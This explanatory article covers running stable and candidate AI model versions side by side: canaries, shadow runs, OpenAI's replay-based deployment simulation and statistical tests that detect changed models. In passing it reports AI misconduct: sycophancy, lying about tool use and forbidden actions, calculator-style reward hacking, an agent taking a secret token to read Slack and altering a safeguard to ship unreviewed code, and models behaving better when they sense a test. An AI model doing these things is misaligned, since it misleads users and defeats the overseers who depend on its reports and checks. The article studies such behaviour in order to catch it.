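# Running conservative and experimental AI model versions side by side in deployment

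## What it means to run two versions of a model at once

Side-by-side deployment means keeping an AI model in service while trying a changed version of it on the same kind of work. The *stable version* is the one that serves most users. The *candidate version* is the changed one the developer is considering for release. The candidate may write answers that no user sees, or it may serve one user in a hundred. In either case, the developer compares its behaviour with the stable version's before going further. A *promotion* is a decision to move the candidate to the next stage or make it the new stable version. A *rollback* is sending the candidate's traffic back to the stable version.

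A hypothetical company has a chat assistant that many users find curt. Its engineers prepare an update meant to make the answers warmer without changing the facts in them. They cannot confirm by reading the update that the facts will stay the same, and a few million people use the assistant every day.

### The parts of a version

A version has five parts, and changing any one of them can change how the assistant behaves. The *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model. The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and context. The *serving software* spreads requests across machines and runs the model's calculations on their chips. The *settings* control things such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

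The engineers in the example could get warmer answers by changing the weights or the system prompt. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried both in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had a model rewrite the replies in real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. On four sets of factual questions, the warm models were on average 7.43 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer than the originals. They then gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions as a system prompt. Accuracy also fell, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

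Users never see the harness, so its influence is easier to overlook. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines it as a set of procedures that run in a loop. The first uses the current state of the task (history, files, plan, remaining budget) to build the context that the model will read. The model then samples an action, a second procedure executes it and updates the state with the result, and a third decides whether to stop. Two harnesses that build context differently give the same model different text to read. The researchers ran five models under each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, and split the variation in scores between the model, the harness, the particular pairing of the two, and chance differences from run to run. The harness and the pairing together accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

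How much the harness matters depends on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models on 156 cases in a simulated bank with written conduct rules. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed each action, and 82.1% when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. For another model, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. The statistical test of whether the harness effect varied between models narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in one harness and 0.698 in another, while GLM-5.1's score hardly changed. So a developer cannot assume that a model's test results in one harness will hold in another.

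Serving software can make a model's answers worse, though it shouldn't and usually doesn't. In August and September 2025, faults in request routing, server configuration and a compiler degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Settings can also make answers worse when nothing is faulty. Users of Anthropic's coding tool found it less intelligent after the company lowered the default reasoning effort, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

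A fair comparison therefore tests one whole stack against another, with as few differences between them as possible. If the warmer assistant also gets a new search tool in the same release, either the warmth or the tool could cause a rise in wrong answers.

### Where the practice came from

Software companies worked this way long before they released language models. Releasing a change to a small part of a service first is usually called *canarying*, after the caged birds that miners used to detect gas. ACM Queue (2018) traces the miners' practice to the physiologist John Scott Haldane in 1913. Jez Humble and Dave Farley had already described the software technique in their book *Continuous Delivery* when *Canary Release* (2014) explained it on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. By then it also had other names, such as phased rollout and incremental rollout. Facebook released new versions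 to its own employees first. At the company IMVU, a system automatically withdrew a release whenever business measures fell by a statistically significant amount.

The practice grew out of experience with outages. New programs and configurations trigger most incidents at Google, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's guide to running large services. Tests before release catch many faults, but a test environment never quite matches the real one, and some defects appear only when real requests arrive.

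### Five ways to run a candidate

Developers of AI models use five main arrangements. They differ in who is exposed to the candidate and in what the developer can learn.

| Arrangement | Who sees the candidate's output | What the developer can measure | Possible harm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay**: the candidate answers stored past conversations | Only the developer | How often replies show a known fault, and whether new faults appear | None to users from the replies; risks to privacy, and to real systems if the candidate can use live tools | Discard the replies |
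| **Shadow run**: the candidate answers copies of live requests, while users see only the stable version's answers | Only the developer | Speed, cost and failures under current load, and differences between replies | Strain on shared systems; duplicate actions if the candidate can use live tools | Stop copying requests |
| **Canary release**: the candidate serves a small share of real traffic first | A few users, sometimes staff | Failures, complaints, and conduct in conversations that the candidate itself has shaped | Real harm to a few people | Route that share back to the stable version |
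| **Staged rollout**: the developer widens the release step by step, with a check before each step | A growing share of users | The same things, with more data at each step | Real harm that grows with the share | Stop widening, or route everyone back |
| **A/B test**: chance assigns users to one version or the other | Everyone assigned to the candidate | The candidate's effect on outcomes such as ratings or return visits | Real harm to that group while the test lasts | End the test and route the group back |

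The warmer assistant might go through them roughly in this order. Ordinary benchmarks would come before any of them and would probably show no problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained warm models that did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smaller models. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the next step, replay, in which developers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply, and have the candidate write a new one. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), uses the new replies both to look for unfamiliar faults and to estimate how common the familiar ones will be. In the example, the engineers set up a *grader*, a model or rule that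 labels whether a reply shows a defined behaviour, in this case agreeing with a user's false belief. The share of replies it flags is the *misbehaviour rate*, which developers usually state per 100,000 replies. Suppose one reply in 200 goes to a user who is both upset and mistaken. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher on questions that combined emotion with a false belief. If that gap carried over, such conversations alone would add about 60 wrong replies per 100,000. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 of a percentage point, which nobody would notice without a grader for that behaviour.

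A shadow run then tests the candidate under the day's real load. AWS's documentation page *Shadow tests* recommends this for measuring things such as speed and error rate, and for testing changes to hardware or serving software as well as to the model. The engineers would learn how many computing resources the warmer replies require, but not how users respond to them, because users reply only to the stable version.

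In a canary release, the company gives the candidate to its own staff, then to 1% of users, and reads the complaints. If nothing alarming turns up, it begins a staged rollout to 5% and then 25% of users, with a check at each stage. At some point it may also run an A/B test to find out whether users prefer the candidate's warmer answers. A good result would not show that the answers are true. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

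In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the table does. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", since both compare two groups at the same time. *Canary Release* advises keeping them separate, because a canary should produce a result in minutes or hours and an A/B test can need days. The two use much the same machinery and are best distinguished by purpose. A canary release is meant to stop a bad change early, while an A/B test measures whether a change achieves what its makers wanted.

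### Why this is safer than a straight replacement

Running two versions at once is safer partly because a faulty new version can fail only the requests it receives. Google gives the example of a release that fails 20% of its requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, it fails 1% of all requests (0.05 × 0.20), instead of the 20% that would fail if it were released to everyone. But on a chart of the whole service, that 1% can pass for ordinary noise, so the developer has to keep separate figures for each version.

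Running both versions at once also makes the comparison fair, because outside events affect both. If everyone switched at once, a comparison of this week's ratings with last week's would also reflect whatever else had changed. Brendan Burns, a Microsoft vice president who spoke about the company's Azure Copilot assistant at a reliability engineers' conference in 2025, said that when Microsoft's Azure cloud service has an outage, users rate its client tools lower simply because they are "a little bit grumpy" (TechTarget, *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps*, 2025). A warmer assistant that launched on the day of an outage would look like a failure in a before-and-after comparison. With two versions running together, the outage lowers both sets of ratings, and the difference between them is still informative. The two versions are never perfectly separated, however. One version's reply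 can shape the user's next request, and if that request goes to the other version, the first has influenced the results it is being compared with. Keeping each user on one version for a whole conversation removes much of this problem.

Finally, the developer can roll back the new version. Because the stable version is still running, this only requires rerouting users, without first finding and repairing the fault. A milder remedy is *fallback*, which sends particular requests to a more conservative model and leaves the newer one in service for the rest. Neither remedy helps a user who has already acted on warm but wrong medical advice, so when harm is hard to repair, the developer has to rely mainly on limiting exposure to the new version.

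### What language models make harder

These methods were developed for programs that either work or fail, and that usually give the same output for the same input. A language model can answer the same question in several ways, partly by design. Its answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the server's changing workload. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Modified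 software made all 1,000 replies identical but ran more slowly. A single pair of differing replies is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two versions, and comparing them requires measuring rates over many replies.

Bad replies also don't produce the error codes that software counts when a web server fails. When the warm assistant agrees with an unhappy user that the Earth is flat, the server records a successful request. Reading the replies doesn't always reveal the problem either. In 26% of rule violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the assistant assured the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action, when the log showed that it had.

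The last difficulty was the main theme of Burns's talk, *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (2025). Its abstract says that releases of AI systems rarely give a clean signal of "working" or "broken", and that any change to a model or prompt may improve some responses and worsen others. Engineers used to run their tests and release the program if everything passed. With prompts, Burns said, "every single change that you make" helps in some places and probably hurts in others, so developers have to judge whether it helps overall. His team still tracked speed and successful responses, but no longer took them as proof that the system worked, and relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He also argued that developers should release a changed prompt as carefully as changed code.

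To judge in aggregate, the team needed far more test cases than people could write, so it had language models generate tens of thousands of them and mark the results. Some listeners objected that a model might pass bad answers or set only questions it could already handle. Burns replied that models have no motive to do so. Niall Murphy, who co-wrote Google's standard book on reliability engineering, disagreed. Burns's reply looks weak, since a grader can share the blind spots of the model it marks without having any motive. But both men thought the volume of testing made automated grading hard to avoid, and both wanted human evaluation at some stage and a gradual release.

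Aggregate results can also hide which users get worse answers. If the warmer assistant pleases most users but misleads a few who are distressed, the average can still improve. The engineers in the example should therefore decide before the release which losses would be unacceptable even if the average improved, and measure those separately at every stage.

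## Shadow runs and replay: testing a candidate on real conversations before release

The engineers testing the warmer assistant can start measuring what it does worse before any user sees its replies. They need real conversations for this, because invented test questions rarely match the mix of distress, mistakes and small talk that users bring. A shadow run uses conversations from the live service, while replay uses stored ones.

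### How a live shadow run works

AWS automates shadow runs for companies that host models on its SageMaker service. The engineers choose a version already in service to test against and decide how long the test should last. Each request then goes through the same steps:

1. The routing software copies the user's request as it arrives.
2. It sends the original to the stable version and the copy to the candidate.
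3. The user receives the stable version's reply. The candidate's reply goes into a log, unless the engineers want only speed and error figures and choose to discard it.
4. The engineers compare the two versions. They can watch speed and errors on a live dashboard, and grade the logged replies later.

Both versions answer the same requests, so neither can look worse just from getting harder questions. A single pair of replies is weak evidence, so the engineers run the same grader over both logs and compare the misbehaviour rates.

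### Why shadowing breaks when a model acts

A shadow run hides the candidate's replies from users, but it does not stop the candidate's actions from taking effect. Suppose a customer asks for a £40 refund and the stable version pays it. The candidate, given a copy of the same request and the same tools, pays another £40. The order of events can also spoil the comparison. If the stable version cancels a booking before the candidate looks it up, the candidate is working on a different problem.

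The engineers could switch off the candidate's tools, but then the test would measure how it handles failed calls. They could allow only tools that read information, which works for a search assistant but not for one that has to change things. They could also give the candidate the results of the stable version's calls, but this works only while both versions make the same calls. The remaining option is to simulate the tools.

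Conversations of more than one turn cause a separate problem, because the user is replying to the stable version. If the stable version lists three hotels and the user writes "book the second one", the message makes no sense after a candidate reply that listed none. Testers usually give the candidate the conversation so far, including the stable version's replies, and ask only for the next reply. This tests each reply separately, in conversations the candidate did not shape, so it could miss harm that builds over many turns, such as a warm assistant gradually leading a lonely user to depend on it.

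Replay shares this weakness, and it cannot show how the candidate handles current load. But it gives engineers much more control. They can choose the sample size, run every new candidate on the same conversations, and rewrite a faulty grader and rescore everything.

### OpenAI's five steps

Replay would be most useful if it could forecast how often a model will misbehave once people are using it. OpenAI's researchers tested whether it can, under the name *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* divides the method into five steps:

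1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model in service. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and drop the rest. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
2. The candidate writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the live one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. This is close to *model diffing*, the search for systematic differences between two models without naming them in advance.
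4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each, and count how often the candidate's replies show each behaviour. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the candidate, they run the same graders on its real conversations and check the forecast.

The notation X→Y means model X answers prefixes taken from conversations with model Y. For example, 5.4→5.2 simulates GPT-5.4 using GPT-5.2's conversations. For a behaviour *c*, r_c(X→Y) is the simulated rate and r_c(X) is the real rate once X is deployed. The closer the two rates are, the better the method works.

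Each simulation covers one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Whose conversations the forecasts cover

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer.

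Replay reuses people's private conversations, so the researchers took only those whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed account identifiers and identifying details before the tests began, and the researchers published only aggregate figures. They left out Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own staff, and traffic from the API (the interface that other companies' software uses to access the models). They also left out the coding tool Codex, except in a separate experiment on staff traffic. For technical reasons, they dropped every conversation with an attached file.

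The forecasts therefore cover only some conversations. People who share their data may differ from people who don't, just as early users of a release can differ from later ones. This could matter a good deal for the warmer assistant, since users in distress may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, sexual content, or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or stating as fact something the model's reasoning treats as untrue.

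The study compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One used *challenging prompts*, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these for launch decisions, but they covered only nine of the behaviours. The other forecast assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

The simplest useful prediction for a launch decision is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so the test gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the gap narrows to 20 correct for replay and 16 for challenging prompts, out of 27. On the full list of 20 behaviours, replay got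 the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

Replay can predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common more easily than it can predict the rate itself. The researchers compared the simulated rates of the new and old models, so a simulator that undercounted both by the same factor would still rank them correctly. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

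The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the common ones high and the rare ones low will correlate strongly with the truth. A better test is whether replay beats the assumption that nothing will change. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
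|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best in the top row, where the rate of lying about tools more than tripled from one model to the next and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. In the bottom three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than using replay.

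### One failed hypothesis and one doubtful success

The researchers had registered their hypotheses publicly in advance. The main one was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates did. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* replies out of *N*, the penalty per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

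The penalty is smallest when *p* equals the real share, K/N, and grows quickly when a forecaster calls something rare and it turns out to be common.

This hypothesis failed. Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Which method had the lower average depended on a few common behaviours. Replay would have had the lower average if fabricated facts were excluded, but not if lying about tools were excluded as well.

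The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. Replay's forecast was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the other nine. This is a fair defence, but it relies on grouping behaviours by how much they changed, which a developer deciding on a release does not yet know.

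The next hypothesis was that replay would beat challenging prompts. It did for six of nine behaviours, with a p-value just under the usual threshold (p = 0.047). The researchers warn against treating this as confirmation, because they found a mistake in their calculation of the challenging-prompts forecasts after looking at the real outcomes. Correcting it improved those forecasts and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They were right to correct it, but the analysis no longer counts as a test fixed in advance.

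The researchers made their final forecasts after the release. They had registered an earlier set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. With the March forecasts, replay's advantage over challenging prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). So the evidence that replay beats OpenAI's older method is encouraging but limited.

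### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

*Calculator hacking* appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or earning credit in training without doing what the trainers wanted. The researchers later found that their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed the behaviour before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, so the audit has been shown to work on only one new problem, and a fairly common one.

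Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast. Replay put GPT-5.4's rate at 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 21 times as high.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, 5.4→5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations. That simulation has the right mix of conversations, so any remaining gap from the real rate must come from the simulated environment. Comparing it with 5.4→5.2 shows the effect of using the older model's conversations. The total error is the product of the two:

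r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

If old conversations double the forecast and a faulty environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect. In practice, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service's. They say they have since fixed this.

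The mix of conversations mattered less, but it changed over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to the next. System prompt changes during those weeks may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and concluded that using only the most recent ones might work better.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

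A model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, this *evaluation awareness* has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote them.

The researchers checked this by having separate copies of GPT-5.2 read conversations and judge whether each was a test or real use. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for traditional evaluations, which included coding benchmarks and mathematics exams. Their reasoning suggested that they relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they mistook for tests came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

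Another measure was how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was evaluating its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests. The last measure was *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the work. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

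Some suspicion of being tested arises even in real use. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter wrote that models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. Tools are also the hardest part to imitate in a replay.

### Simulating the tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them depend on files and services that have since changed. Rebuilding everything exactly is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model live access instead could cause the very harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff, using records of GPT-5.4's work to simulate GPT-5.5. The simulating model had four aids:

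- the record of the original task, so that an identical call could get an identical result, and a service that had been down could stay down
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed-off environment where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, the rate was 49.5%, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 redid tasks from its own traffic, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice more.

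OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, each done by both Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra was also less prone to most minor faults, but it searched for credentials more often.

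The tools had to be simulated because, in a shadow run with live tools, the actions in the flagged cases would have been real. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that the user had allowed this. In another case, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

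The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated version in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. This awareness might partly explain Astra's good behavior. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check catches only awareness that appears in the written reasoning. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true awareness may be higher, as Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out. The comparison is decent evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on this kind of work, but weaker evidence of how often Astra will misbehave for outside customers. OpenAI presents it mainly as a guide to internal risk.

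### What outsiders can do

Only the developer holds the private conversations used for replay, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

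*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations again predicted roughly which faults were common and which were rare, with a correlation of 0.65. They also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the old conversations contained none. For six behaviours tied to tools and longer tasks, raw forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

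Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader made the average forecast only somewhat worse, but errors roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain. That behaviour is easier to judge when the grader knows how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. The researchers are unsure why. WildChat may capture something that carries over to dangerous situations, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the comparison with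 o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out that bias.

### Rare harms and new abilities

If the warmer assistant has a fault that nobody has thought of, an audit's chance of finding it depends on how often the fault appears in the sample. OpenAI's researchers calculated how rare a fault could be and still be found in their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, assuming that the audit would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times.

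A fault with a true rate of 10 in 700,000 would appear ten times on average, but nine times or fewer in almost half of samples that size. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of missing even one new kind of fault and assumed there would be no more than ten, which allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each. A fault must appear about 20 times on average for the chance of nine or fewer appearances to fall that low. That is a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000, or one reply in 35,000.

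The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4. This suggests that none occurred more often than that, provided the audit detects everything that appears ten times. Smaller samples are less sensitive. With 200,000 replies, the same calculation gives a limit of 10 per 100,000.

An unrealistic simulation raises the limit further. Calculator hacking would appear about 70 times in 200,000 replies at its real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, but only three or four times at the rate predicted by replay for GPT-5.4. If the behavior had been new in that model, an audit of 200,000 simulated replies could easily have missed it.

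A known fault is easier to count, because a grader already checks for it. Even so, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times daily. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for this. They still think having people attack the model on purpose is necessary.

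Many of the graders also depend on models reasoning openly. A grader that looks for a gap between a model's reasoning and what it tells the user has to have access to both. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in readable reasoning, in remarks Transformer quoted when Astra came out.

Replay cannot test situations that old conversations do not contain, even with larger samples and better graders. People ask a model for what they believe it can do. Users who found the old assistant curt may never have confided in it, in which case the engineers have no stored conversations that show how the warmer one responds when users do. New abilities create the same gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that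 the company's existing pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

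## Finding how two versions differ

After a shadow run or a replay, the engineers have thousands of pairs of replies, one from each version. They have to work out whether the versions behave differently, what the differences are, and whether any of them matter. A method that works well for one of these questions can be useless for the others.

The engineers know the warmer assistant has changed because they changed it. But they also make changes that nobody should notice, such as moving the model to cheaper chips. They also need the stable version to stay the same while it serves as the baseline. Companies that rent a model through an API know less, since the provider may alter it without telling them. Researchers designed the detection methods below mainly for those companies, but a developer can use them too.

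### Why one version gives varying answers

Some of the variation in a version's answers is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score *z*, called a *logit*, for every token it might write next. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, and raising it increases the chance of sampling unlikely tokens. The rounding that Thinking Machines traced to the server's workload causes the rest of the variation by slightly changing the scores.

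*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, even at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's output varied about a quarter of the time when prompts were repeated, and Llama 3.1 8B's less than a tenth of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding hardly moves probabilities close to 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can therefore change the model's choice when options are nearly tied, but not when the model is confident in one.

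A difference between two versions is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of one version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports both figures for chatbots that scored the same presidential actions twice a day. Two runs of one model differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the model, while different models usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88. The exception was Claude Opus under two different settings, which differed by 0.38 points. Two runs under the same setting differed by about as much, so the scores gave no evidence that the setting mattered.

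### Comparing the text of the replies

Statisticians call this kind of comparison a *two-sample test*. The tester draws replies from both versions and asks how likely such a large gap would be if the versions were the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the idea to language models. Long replies almost never match word for word, so a test that counted identical replies would need enormous samples. They counted instead the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If k is that count, y and y′ are replies from the stable version, and w and w′ are replies from the candidate, the distance between the versions is

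MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

where E means the average over many pairs. The name is short for *maximum mean discrepancy*. Suppose two stable replies share a token at 12 of 50 positions on average, two candidate replies do the same, and a stable and a candidate reply share only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be 12 and the distance would be zero.

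With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The researchers set its false-alarm rate at 5%. The alterations were watermarking and storing the model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to catch the mildest loss of precision. It could also detect training on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. This matters to the engineers because training meant for one kind of conversation can alter others.

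In the summer of 2024, Gao and her colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that did not match those from Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar, but a company that checked every hour would still face a large bill.

### Log-probability tracking

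Comparing text discards information, because a small change to a model can shift its probabilities without changing the words it writes. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, based a test on them. They send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities. After repeating this several times for each version, they average each token's values and compute

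S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are token i's averages under the two versions and n is the number of different tokens seen. If a token is missing from one list, they fill in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and three requests to each version:

| Request | Stable, "Hello" | Stable, "The" | Candidate, "Hello" | Candidate, "The" |
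|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.22 | −0.62 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.18 | −0.61 | −0.98 |
| Average | −0.51 | −1.20 | −0.61 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "The", so S = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

A *permutation test* shows whether 0.15 is large. The tester pools the six requests, ignores which version each came from, and computes S for each of the 20 ways to split them into two groups of three. The true split and its mirror image give 0.15, and the other 18 give between 0.04 and 0.06. The p-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed S, which is 2 in 20, or 0.10. With three requests per version, the p-value can never be lower than this, so the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the two versions' values never overlap. Ten requests per version, the number in the researchers' experiments,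 allow 184,756 splits, and an equally clean gap would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

The shuffling also accounts for run-to-run variation. If a version's log probabilities vary widely from one request to the next, the shuffled groups will also differ more, and S has to be larger to stand out. But this assumes that the variation affects both versions alike. If the engineers query the stable version at a quiet hour and the candidate at a busy one, the difference in server workload could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Alternating requests between the versions removes most of that risk and is easy when both are running.

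### How small a change the tests can detect

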